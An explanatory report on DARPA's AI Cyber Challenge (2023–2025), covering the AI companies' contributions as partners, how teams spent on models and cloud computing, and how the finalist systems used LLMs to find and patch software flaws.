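# Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

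## The contest and how the four companies came to join it

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a public contest to build programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran it from August 2023 to August 2025. ARPA-H, the government's agency for health research, joined in March 2024. As industry partners, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models, cloud computing and advice.

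DARPA's purpose is "to prevent technological surprise", according to its then director Arati Prabhakar, whom Carnegie Mellon University quoted in 2016. In AIxCC it turned to flaws in open-source software, code that anyone may read, copy and build into a product. Volunteers write and maintain much of it. When DARPA (2023) launched the contest, it cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones to electrical grids. One mistake in a popular component can expose many organizations at once. According to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the Heartbleed bug had been in circulation for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it in 2014, and by then it had left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft.

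### What the systems had to do

Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds flaws in another program's source code, proves that they are real and writes patches that remove them from the code. Each proof, which the organizers called a proof of vulnerability (PoV), is an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw.

Suppose a hospital program that prints wristbands sets aside memory for a 20-letter name. The flaw is that it copies in the name from the admissions form without checking its length. A longer name overwrites other data in memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully may be able to take over the machine. The PoV is a form with a 500-letter name, which crashes the program every time. The patch is a line of code that counts the letters and rejects a name that does not fit. Removing names from the wristbands would stop the crash too, so the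 organizers also tested whether a patched program still worked properly.

The established automatic way to find such flaws is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. A fuzzer would probably find the overlong name. It does worse when the faulty code runs only after a check that random inputs rarely pass, such as one for a strict file format.

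Teams in AIxCC used large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text and code, which they rented from companies over the internet. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The partners gave the teams credits, prepaid allowances for using models or cloud computers. Many systems ran an LLM as an agent, which repeatedly uses a tool, such as a code search or a debugger, and selects its next step based on the result.

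To score the contest, the organizers needed flaws whose location they already knew, so they copied real open-source projects and added new flaws to the copies. These synthetic vulnerabilities had "never been seen by any person or LLM before", program manager Andrew Carney says in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), so no model could have memorized the answers. One of the projects was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's lead developer, examines the flaws planted in it. Because the rest of the code was real, a CRS could also find a zero-day, a real flaw that the software's maintainers did not yet know about.

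### The announcement of August 2023

The White House and DARPA announced the contest on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. The four companies had already joined. The White House promised almost $20 million in prizes, and $7 million to help small businesses compete. It said of the companies only that they were "lending their expertise and making their cutting-edge technology available". Prabhakar, by then the White House's science adviser, said much the same at a briefing, SecurityWeek reported. Neither the White House nor DARPA said how much the companies would contribute, which models they would provide or what they would get in return. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later each gave every team in the final $50,000 in credits.

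The two announcements also left out how DARPA had recruited the partners. The White House placed the contest within its wider AI policy. A month earlier, it had secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies to manage the risks of their technology. A public test of several companies' LLMs was due to start later in the week of the announcements at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Cybersecurity Dive named Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the participants. It is a reasonable guess that the partnership grew out of the same conversations, but neither DARPA nor the White House said so or described the contest as one of the commitments.

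DEF CON scheduled a 20-minute panel with all four companies for 11 August, led by Perri Adams, who managed the contest for DARPA at the time. The programme entry, *DARPA Announces an AI Cyber Initiative*, lists Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security policy alongside senior security staff from Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

DARPA had run a contest of this kind before. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in August 2016, seven machines played Capture the Flag for almost ten hours: each had to patch its own software while looking for weaknesses in its opponents'. Mayhem, a system by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, took the first prize of $2 million. The organizers had written the software specially for the event. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, the fullest study of AIxCC, describe two main differences. The 2016 machines attacked compiled programs on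 a purpose-built operating system, whereas AIxCC used the source code of real projects in the languages C and Java. And the 2016 teams had no LLMs. (The study is not an outsider's account: its authors include the leader of Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to organize it.)

The 2016 contest took place before LLMs, which largely explains why the later one had AI companies as partners. A university group or a small firm could write its own fuzzer but could not train a leading LLM, and by 2023 a handful of companies controlled access to the best ones. It was unclear whether LLMs would help. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, recalled in the podcast that the specialists who entered were "pretty skeptical" and expected traditional program analysis to win.

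### From 42 teams to seven

Under the original plan, a qualifying round would pick up to 20 teams for a semifinal, and up to five of those would reach the final. Small businesses could apply for DARPA funding, and anyone else could enter without it. In March 2024, after a run of cyberattacks on hospitals and other health services, ARPA-H joined and committed another $20 million (DARPA, 2024). Prize money eventually totaled $29.5 million.

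Forty-two teams entered. For the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA ran nearly 40 systems on altered copies of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika (DARPA, 2024). Together, the systems found synthetic vulnerabilities in all five projects and patched some of them in four. They also found one real bug in SQLite3.

DARPA took seven teams into the final instead of five and gave each $2 million to improve its system over a year. The finalists were Trail of Bits, Shellphish, Theori, Lacrosse, Team Atlanta, 42-b3yond-6ug and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. Shellphish had come third in 2016, and one of Theori's members had been on that year's winning team. To accept the money, each team had to agree to open-source its CRS afterwards.

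The organizers changed the rules between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, a system earned nothing for a patch unless it had first produced its own PoV, which put systems that were better at patching vulnerabilities than at finding them at a disadvantage. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against the PoVs of all the teams. They also gave each team a budget and control of its own cloud computers, and held three unscored rounds so that everyone could find technical faults.

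### The scored round

The round that decided the ranking was under way by 2 July 2025, when Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, posted *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025). The round lasted 142.7 hours, and no one could touch the systems while it ran. The teams faced 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects. In 16 of them, the flaws could be anywhere in the code. The other 32 simulated a developer submitting a change, and the systems had to check that change.

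Zhang and colleagues explain that points reflected how much time a submission would save a human developer. A PoV was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A CRS could earn 1 more by correctly judging whether a warning from an automatic code checker was real. It could also submit a "bundle" linking the PoV, patch and warning for the same flaw, which earned up to 7 points if every link was right and lost up to 7 if any was wrong. The value of PoVs, patches and verdicts on warnings fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through the allotted time earned 4.5 points.

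Wrong answers carried a price as well. The organizers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system that is right nine times in ten loses almost nothing by this formula; at 50% it loses about 6%, and at 40% about 13%.

That penalty decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before deductions, but fewer than a third of its patches counted as accurate, and it finished with 210.7 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8. Much of its lead came from reliability. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori all but stopped scoring partway through, probably after one very large project filled their disks, while Team Atlanta's scored to the end. The ranking is therefore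 a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws.

DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta received $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

### What the systems found

The table shows all the teams' combined results on synthetic vulnerabilities. The figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and Carney's award-ceremony slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

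| | Semifinal (2024) | Scored round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

At the ceremony, Carney said the final had 70 synthetic vulnerabilities, which meant the teams had found 77% of them (54) and patched 61% (43). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, but the old figure still appears in places, including DARPA's own podcast. DARPA's statement that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified" can also mislead, because 68% is the share of all 63. The teams patched about 80% of the 54 they found.

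These are totals for all seven systems. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that its own system, which came second, found 28 vulnerabilities and produced 19 patches. The rise from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final does not measure how much the technology itself improved. The teams had another year of work and better models available, but they also had new targets and a more lenient rule on patches, and DARPA has not separated the effects of these changes.

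Counts of the zero-days differ. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, six in C code and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, of which the systems patched 12. The most likely reason for the gap is timing. Carney's slide marked the figures as awaiting further information until disclosure to the maintainers was complete, while the academic study drew on the full contest database.

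The count also depends on what qualifies as a flaw. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit, oversaw the reporting of these finds to maintainers. Writing for OSTIF in May 2026, Woeste said in *Hack to the Future* that engineers had reproduced all 27 candidate issues from the contest, but that some turned out not to be security problems. Users of the document library Apache POI, for instance, are warned to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so an input that only causes an error does not qualify. Maintainers had fixed other issues before the engineers got to them, and an existing fuzzing service had already reported one. The number of zero-days, strictly defined, is therefore somewhat lower than 27, but Woeste does not say by how much.

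All seven teams published their systems, four of them on the day of the awards. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that applied the technology to critical infrastructure software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time the prize programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of the money.

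## What each company gave and how much of it the teams used

When registration for the contest opened in December 2023, DARPA announced in *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) that the companies would give eligible teams credits for models and computing, and would also design challenges. The credits came in two batches, a small one for the semifinal in 2024 and a larger one for the seven finalists. The table shows the amounts that DARPA (2025) announced in March 2025.

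| | Semifinal, per team | Final, per team | Final, all seven teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Google | $5,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| OpenAI | $5,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Microsoft | $5,000 | none announced | none announced |

Each finalist received $150,000 in credits to develop its system, far less than the $2 million in prize money it had just won. The semifinal credits would have totaled $840,000 if all 42 teams had qualified for them, but DARPA did not say how many did.

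Press reports disagree about whether Microsoft made one of the larger gifts. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* lists it as a fourth donor of $350,000. DARPA named only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as did its co-organizer ARPA-H in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* and The Record in *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. Those three gave $1.05 million in total, so any figure of more than $1 million from each company is the total misreported as a single gift.

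### Company by company

Anthropic's semifinal credits were for its Claude models, according to *Anthropic*, a page on the AIxCC website. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI added technical support to their credits. DARPA did not explain what this support involved.

OpenAI gave the same amounts as Anthropic, according to DARPA. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own account. Teams could also access OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

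Google's semifinal credits were for its cloud services, which included AI models. AIxCC's *Google* also points teams to Google's existing startup program, which covered up to $350,000 of an AI startup's cloud costs. This program is unrelated to Google's later gift to the finalists, which was also $350,000.

Google's most useful contribution may have been OSS-Fuzz, its free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers built all of the final's challenges on it. OSS-Fuzz supplied the tools for compiling each project and the harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs to one part of the software. This reduced the engineering work of preparing each project, which had been substantial for the semifinal. The OSS-Fuzz team also helped the organizers add important projects that the service did not yet cover. Four finalists started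 their fuzzers with sample inputs collected from OSS-Fuzz or from ClusterFuzz, the Google software behind it. But Google had not built any of this for DARPA, and any team could have used the public parts without a partnership.

Microsoft made the largest nominal offer. AIxCC's *Microsoft* lists up to $150,000 in Azure credits for eligible startups, along with more than $200,000 worth of business products. Chappell (2024) repeated the offer for the company in *Microsoft AI Powering DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. It came from an existing startup program, so a university team would presumably have received nothing from it. The amounts were upper limits, and neither source shows how much any team received.

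For the final, DARPA credited Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, with giving expert advice to the organizers and teams. The contest also used GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Teams submitted their systems through private GitHub repositories, and simulated events on GitHub triggered the challenges. DARPA did not list the use of GitHub among Microsoft's contributions. In 2023, DARPA said all four companies would design challenges, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the challenge design to the organizers.

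### Access to the models

According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), systems in the semifinal could use only models from three of the donors: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each system had four hours and up to $100 of model use per challenge. Chappell had invited teams to fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose) on Azure, but the semifinal's restrictions seem to have ruled this out.

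The final was less restrictive. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) let teams use their own models if they ran them on Azure, got them approved a week in advance and released them with the rest of the system. Commercial models still needed approval, but not all came from the partners. Team Atlanta spent a little on models from xAI, which was not a partner.

During a round, a system could connect only to the organizers' servers, the approved model services and whatever it needed to build and run the challenges. Teams paid the same prices as other customers, and each provider limited how fast their systems could send requests. In each of the first two practice rounds, a team could spend $10,000 on LLMs and $20,000 on Azure. In the scored round, it could spend $50,000 on LLMs and $85,000 on Azure. The scored round's LLM budget came to about $1,000 per challenge,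 ten times the semifinal limit. If a team exceeded its LLM or Azure budget, nothing it submitted afterwards counted.

The $50,000 LLM budget was different from the $50,000 in credits that each team received from each of three companies. DARPA described the credits as support for developing the systems. The budget applied to a single round, and a team could divide it among the approved providers as it liked.

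DARPA has not said who paid for that budget. According to the guide, the organizers supplied and paid for the Azure subscriptions used in each round. For LLMs, the guide mentions only that the organizers supplied the keys, the codes that give a program access to a company's models. The organizers may have paid the three companies for the LLM use, or the companies may have donated it on top of the other credits.

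In the scored round, Microsoft was DARPA's supplier, and the guide contains no evidence that it gave the computing away. Neither side has mentioned a discount, though one is possible. The seven Azure budgets for the scored round came to $595,000. Each finalist had another $100,000 of Azure use for development, but it is unclear from the guide who paid for that. Together, these allowances came to about $1.3 million, more than the three companies gave in LLM credits.

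### Spending in the scored round

The table lists the teams in order of finish, with spending in thousands of dollars. The figures for each team come from Zhang and colleagues. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All LLMs | Azure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 20.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 73.9 | 103.3 |
| Trail of Bits | 20.6 | 0.6 | – | 21.1 | 18.5 | 39.6 |
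| Theori | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 20.3 | 31.8 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Shellphish | 2.6 | 0.4 | – | 2.9 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 1.1 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Lacrosse | 0.3 | 0.4 | <0.1 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| All teams | 54.8 | 19.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 | 276.6 | 355.5 |

Of the roughly $79,000 that the teams spent on LLMs, about 69% went to Anthropic's models, 25% to OpenAI's and 6% to Google's. Anthropic's lead came mostly from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, which accounted for almost three quarters of the spending on Claude. The other five teams spent $14,200 on Anthropic's models and $12,500 on OpenAI's. Theori, which finished third, spent more than twice as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's.

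Cloud computing cost far more than the models. Azure accounted for about $277,000, or 78% of all spending, and much of that presumably went to fuzzing, which needs many processors but no LLM.

The teams used less than a quarter of the combined LLM budget and less than half of the Azure budget. Team Atlanta came closest to the limits, using 59% of its LLM budget and 87% of its Azure budget. Some of the other teams had little chance to spend more because their systems stopped working before the round ended.

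Trail of Bits called LLMs "money well-spent", noting that the top two teams had also spent the most on them. Seven systems, several of which broke down, are too few to show that the spending caused the result. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain spent slightly more on LLMs than Theori but scored 57 points fewer. Trail of Bits also calculated that Theori had the lowest total spending per point, at $151, followed by Trail of Bits at $181 and Team Atlanta at $263. Lacrosse, which scored fewer than ten points, spent $751 per point.

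Spending is also a poor measure of how often a team used a model, because prices differ so much. On Carney's slides, the three models that Team Atlanta used most were all from OpenAI. *Atlantis Infrastructure*, a post about the team's system, explains that this ranking is by number of requests. Two thirds of the team's LLM spending went to Anthropic. According to the post, the team planned to divide the $50,000 budget into about $22,000 for Anthropic, $20,000 for OpenAI and $8,000 for Google. The system spent most of Anthropic's share but only about a third of the other two.

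All these figures may be somewhat low. The organizers calculated LLM spending from logs sent by the teams' own systems, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the token logs are incomplete and show only minimum use. Carney's totals are slightly higher than theirs, at $82,000 for LLMs and $359,000 overall. The gap is too small to affect the comparison between companies, but missing logs could matter more for a single team.

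### Use during development

The teams used LLMs for up to two years before the scored round, but much less is known about that period. DARPA's published totals cover only the scored round, so they do not show how much of the $1.05 million in development credits the teams used.

Shellphish, a team that UC Santa Barbara's security lab helped lead, used more than 10 billion OpenAI tokens over two years, according to the university's post *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*. That is equivalent to about 7.5 billion English words. The figure is a minimum because it comes from an award. OpenAI's *Tokens of Appreciation* (2025) describes awards for customers who have passed 10 billion, 100 billion or a trillion tokens.

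In the scored round, which decided the contest, Shellphish spent about $400 on OpenAI's models. Even at 50 cents per million tokens, that would have bought 800 million tokens, less than a tenth of what the team used over the two years. Nearly all of Shellphish's use of OpenAI's models therefore came before that round.

Whether OpenAI's $50,000 gift could have covered this depends on which models the team used. The gift would have paid for 10 billion tokens at an average price of up to $5 per million, or 100 billion at up to 50 cents per million. In those years, OpenAI charged less than a dollar per million tokens for its smallest models and several dollars for its larger ones. The gift could therefore have covered 10 billion tokens on a sensible mix of models, but 100 billion only if the team used the cheapest models almost exclusively.

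### The cost of a result

DARPA reported that the systems spent an average of about $152 per "competition task". It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slide defines the $152 as the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a PoV, a patch, a correct verdict on a warning or a bundle. A system that dealt fully with a single flaw could record three or four successes, so the $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing one flaw.

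Even on that definition, the figure is hard to reproduce. At $152 each, total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,360 successes, but the accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 submissions that counted as accurate (some 203 PoVs, 99 patches, 38 verdicts and 91 bundles), or about $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, which earned no points. Lacrosse alone generated more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw before its system crashed. DARPA has not published the calculation, so this explanation is a guess.

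The cost per distinct flaw is more useful for comparison with bug bounties, since a company normally pays only once for each flaw. By DARPA's count, the systems found 72 flaws, 54 synthetic and 18 real, at an average cost of about $5,000 each. Zhang and colleagues counted more zero-days, which lowers the average to about $4,500.

Those averages are high partly because seven systems were searching for the same flaws, whereas a user would normally run just one. Each system could have only one accurate PoV per flaw in each challenge. Dividing each team's spending by its accurate PoVs gives about $2,400 for Team Atlanta, $1,400 for Trail of Bits and $900 for Theori. These are still reasonable prices for a proven flaw, but they are at least six times DARPA's figure. They also leave out the cost of building the systems, including engineers' time and LLM use during development.

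## How the finalists built commercial models into their systems

All seven finalists used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and five could also use Google's. Each finalist used LLMs for specific tasks between steps handled by conventional tools, and those tools checked most of the models' output.

### One flaw, step by step

The hospital program from the earlier example copies a patient's name into a 20-letter space without checking its length. If the admissions form now arrived as a compressed file, the program would reject almost any random input before it got to the name. Based on Zhang and colleagues' survey of the finalists' code, a typical system would have handled the flaw roughly as follows.

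The system first compiles the program with a sanitizer, a standard tool that halts a program when it misuses memory, and starts many fuzzers at once. The fuzzers make no progress because their inputs do not decompress. An LLM then reads the harness, works out what a valid form looks like and writes a short Python script that generates compressed forms with many different names. Six of the seven teams used LLMs to produce starting inputs like these. Four also called the model again when the fuzzers could not get past a particular check.

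In most systems, LLMs also looked for the flaw directly. They read the source code and listed suspect passages. In three systems they had help from static analyzers, conventional tools that search code for bad patterns without running it. An agent then took a suspect passage, here the line that copies the name, and tried to write a PoV for it. Some agents could use a debugger, which pauses a running program to show what is in its memory. Three teams split this job between two agents. One found an input that reached the line, and the other changed that input until the line failed. The system then ran the result to check whether the program crashed. Failed attempts went to the fuzzers, since an input that almost works is a good place to start.

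The crash report shows where the program stopped, which may be far from the mistake. Four teams therefore had one agent trace the root cause before another wrote the patch. Each system compiled the patched program and reran the PoV, and six of the seven also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the system sent the error message back to the model for another try. Shellphish and Fuzzing Brain also briefly fuzzed some of their patched programs, and three teams asked an LLM whether the patch fixed the cause or only hid the crash.

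### Switching among companies' models

Five teams sent their requests through LiteLLM, an open-source program that takes requests written in one format, translates each into the format the chosen model's company uses, and sends it on. This lets engineers change models without rewriting the agent, or have the system switch to another company's model when the first is unavailable.

Team Atlanta used LiteLLM to avoid depending on one vendor. In the practice rounds, the team had run into token limits, exhausted quotas and unexplained outages. The team also used LiteLLM to manage spending. *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), explains that for each challenge, the system gave each of its main parts a separate key with its own spending cap, so that overspending on bug-finding could not use up the money for patches.

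Anthropic's standard limits on tokens per minute were too low for systems that had to handle up to eight challenges at once, and routing could not solve this problem. According to Kim and colleagues, the organizers negotiated limits more than four times as high, while OpenAI's and Google's ordinary limits were sufficient. Since the teams spent more on Claude than on all other models together, the higher limits may have mattered as much to them as some of the credits.

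### The designs compared

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, relied on several independent methods for each job. Eight patching agents worked on the flaws, and the system submitted the first patch that compiled and stopped the PoV. The table shows the five agents the team wrote for commercial models. Its results count patches that passed the automatic checks in the scored round. Kim and colleagues reconstructed these counts from incomplete logs.

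| Agent | Models | Flaws attempted | Passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o4-mini (OpenAI) | 36 | 29 |
| Prism | o4-mini | 39 | 29 |
| Vincent | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37 | 27 |
| Martian | o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 20 |
| ClaudeLike | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 0 |

ClaudeLike patched no flaws, but that result means little because it was a backup that received only flaws other agents had failed to patch. Two open-source tools, Aider and SWE-Agent, were also backups and together patched one flaw. The eighth agent used a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

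Together the agents produced passing patches for 42 flaws, and the organizers accepted the patches for 31 after checking them by hand. The best single agent produced passing patches for 29 before that check, though it had not attempted all 42. Using several companies' models helped in some cases. Vincent, which ran on Gemini, was the only agent to produce a passing patch for two of the flaws in Wireshark, a network analysis program, after agents using Claude and OpenAI's models had tried both. Team Atlanta reported that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, often beat larger models at its tasks.

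Trail of Bits divided the work of its system, Buttercup, into narrow, fixed steps and used LLMs only where conventional tools fell short. In patching, one agent found the root cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the code and a fourth studied any failure. The team used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, believing that mid-priced models could handle such small tasks. It avoided the most expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

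Trail of Bits fed 12.8 billion tokens into its models, three times as many as Team Atlanta, but paid about $8,000 less. Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models and their longer answers helped Team Atlanta win. This is possible, but it can't be determined from the contest results, because Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, almost stopped scoring partway through.

Theori gave its agents the most freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, organized its work around a list of suspected bugs, which an LLM had to rank cheaply. An LLM produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. When a model is asked whether a passage of code contains a real bug, the probability it assigns to "yes" can be used to rank that suspected bug, without the model having to write an explanation. OpenAI's models could return these probabilities, which may be one reason Theori spent more on them than on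 Claude.

RoboDuck could also patch a suspected bug without a PoV. Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches made this way, for flaws that are easier to recognize in the code than to trigger. Team Atlanta's own system could do the same, but the team turned the feature off to protect its accuracy. RoboDuck's low patch accuracy, which kept Theori out of second place, came mostly from bursts of wrong submissions on one or two challenges.

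All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, wrote 23 LLM strategies, each a short Python program. They differed in how much code they gave the model and what information they included about common types of flaw. LLMs had also written more than 90% of the system's code. Lacrosse started each patch with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones if that failed. It also had several models vote on which suspected bugs to take seriously.

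Shellphish built the broadest system, with 53 components. It was the only team whose LLMs added notes to the source code to guide the fuzzer toward changes in the program's state worth exploring. 42-b3yond-6ug instead relied on fuzzing and program analysis to find flaws, using LLMs only to write starting inputs. For patches, it ran one agent with 16 combinations of settings and background information.

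### What the models added

The contest did not test any system with its LLMs switched off, so the best evidence of what they contributed comes from baselines that Zhang and colleagues ran afterwards. Their study was peer-reviewed and, according to Georgia Tech, was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Its authors include contestants from Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse. The senior author, Team Atlanta's leader Taesoo Kim, now lists Microsoft as an affiliation alongside Georgia Tech. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta funded the work. There is little room for bias in the counts of flaws, which come from the organizers' database, but more in the explanations of why one design did better than another.

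As a baseline without LLMs, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on each target three times, for up to six hours each time. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities. They did much better in C, where they found 30 of 40, than in Java, where they found only 4 of 23. Java inputs tend to have stricter formats, and many of the Java flaws cause hangs instead of clean crashes.

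The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in challenges that simulated a code change, so the systems could read the new lines and target them. Others required inputs that random generation rarely produces, such as a valid spreadsheet file, compressed data or a particular text pattern. An LLM can often work out from the code what input is needed and write it. LLMs did worse when the input had to pass through several steps of encryption, where one small mistake ruins the result.

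LLMs probably account for these 22 finds, though this is an inference. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain added little to basic fuzzing except LLMs, and each found several flaws that the baseline had missed. The two teams whose conventional fuzzers targeted particular lines of code made no unique finds with them on code changes. However, the baseline might have found more with a longer run or better starting inputs.

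Still, a system could find most of the flaws without using LLMs heavily. 42-b3yond-6ug found 41, two fewer than Team Atlanta, while spending less than a twentieth as much on LLMs. It came sixth because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its points for patches.

Patching depended far more on LLMs, since every finalist used them to write the fixes. To see how much the elaborate systems added, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 63 flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They supplied the PoVs and crash reports, so the agent did not have to find the flaws itself. Over three runs, it fixed 53 flaws with patches that compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the tests. Two experts read the patches and judged 20 of them wrong, leaving 33 correct. MultiRetrieval, the Team Atlanta agent, did slightly worse on the same test, with 31 correct out of 57.

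The wrong patches show how little the automatic checks prove. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges. Several stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. The experiment with Claude Code cost about $120 in model use, less than $2 per flaw, and the checking took a person-week.

The best finalists patched more accurately than Claude Code. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong, compared with 38% of Claude Code's. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the finalists mostly patched flaws they had found themselves, which may have been easier. But together the finalists fixed 16 flaws that neither baseline agent could. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program or have an LLM review earlier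 failures.

Stability affected the ranking more than any of this did. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only their baseline techniques would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably on every challenge. Besides the failures of Trail of Bits and Theori, Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and Shellphish set its LLM budget incorrectly. Even Atlantis silently failed on every challenge built from Apache POI. Hours before the submission deadline, Team Atlanta discovered that Atlantis would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, and that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every test project.

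### Could the models have memorized the answers?

Trail of Bits objected in 2024 that LLMs may have memorized historic flaws. A model trained on public code has probably seen many well-known flaws and their published fixes. If a contest reuses those flaws, the model may produce a correct patch from memory, which would not show how it would handle a new flaw.

The organizers wrote most of the final's flaws by hand, so models could not copy the exact fixes for those flaws from memory. Memory could still help, because the organizers modeled many of the new flaws on old ones and put them into projects that the models had probably seen. Zhang and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their baselines partly because its training data ended in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed.

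The objection is stronger for tests on published flaws. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post on a benchmark of the same name by Shen and colleagues, reports that about one in four of agents' fixes are memorized patches. It also reports that counting every patch that stops the crash as a success inflates agents' success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. That fits what the experts found when they read Claude Code's patches.

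### Dependence on commercial models

Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. Its Llama model selected which pieces of code to show a commercial model, which then wrote the patch.

The idea came from a flaw in the web server Nginx in the semifinal. When Aider did not have the definitions of two data types, only 5 of its 20 patches compiled, and with them 18 of 20 did. Team Atlanta therefore trained Llama by trial and error to ask for missing definitions over several turns. Kim and colleagues give the reward as

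R = λ₁ × R(format) + λ₂ × R(soundness)

The first term rewards a properly written request at each turn. The second applies only at the end, after a general-purpose model such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini has used the collected code to write a patch. It depends on whether the patch compiles, keeps the program working and removes the flaw. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. So even the one open-weight model in the final was used to make a commercial model more useful. Kim and colleagues' table of agents' results in the final does not include the open-weight model.

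Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of interest in fine-tuning to the contest's incentives. Fine-tuning is expensive, its results are uncertain, and good training data on security flaws is hard to get, so writing better prompts for a leading commercial model was a safer use of a team's time. The partners' gifts presumably also encouraged teams to use commercial models, since teams had credits and a separate budget for them, whereas running their own model used up part of the Azure budget. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests include a separate track for open-weight models, which would be cheaper for volunteer projects to run and easier to adapt.

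Even after the contest, the released version of Atlantis needs a Microsoft Azure account and paid access to outside LLMs. Team Atlanta has been working on a version that runs on a single workstation.

### Newer models on the same flaws

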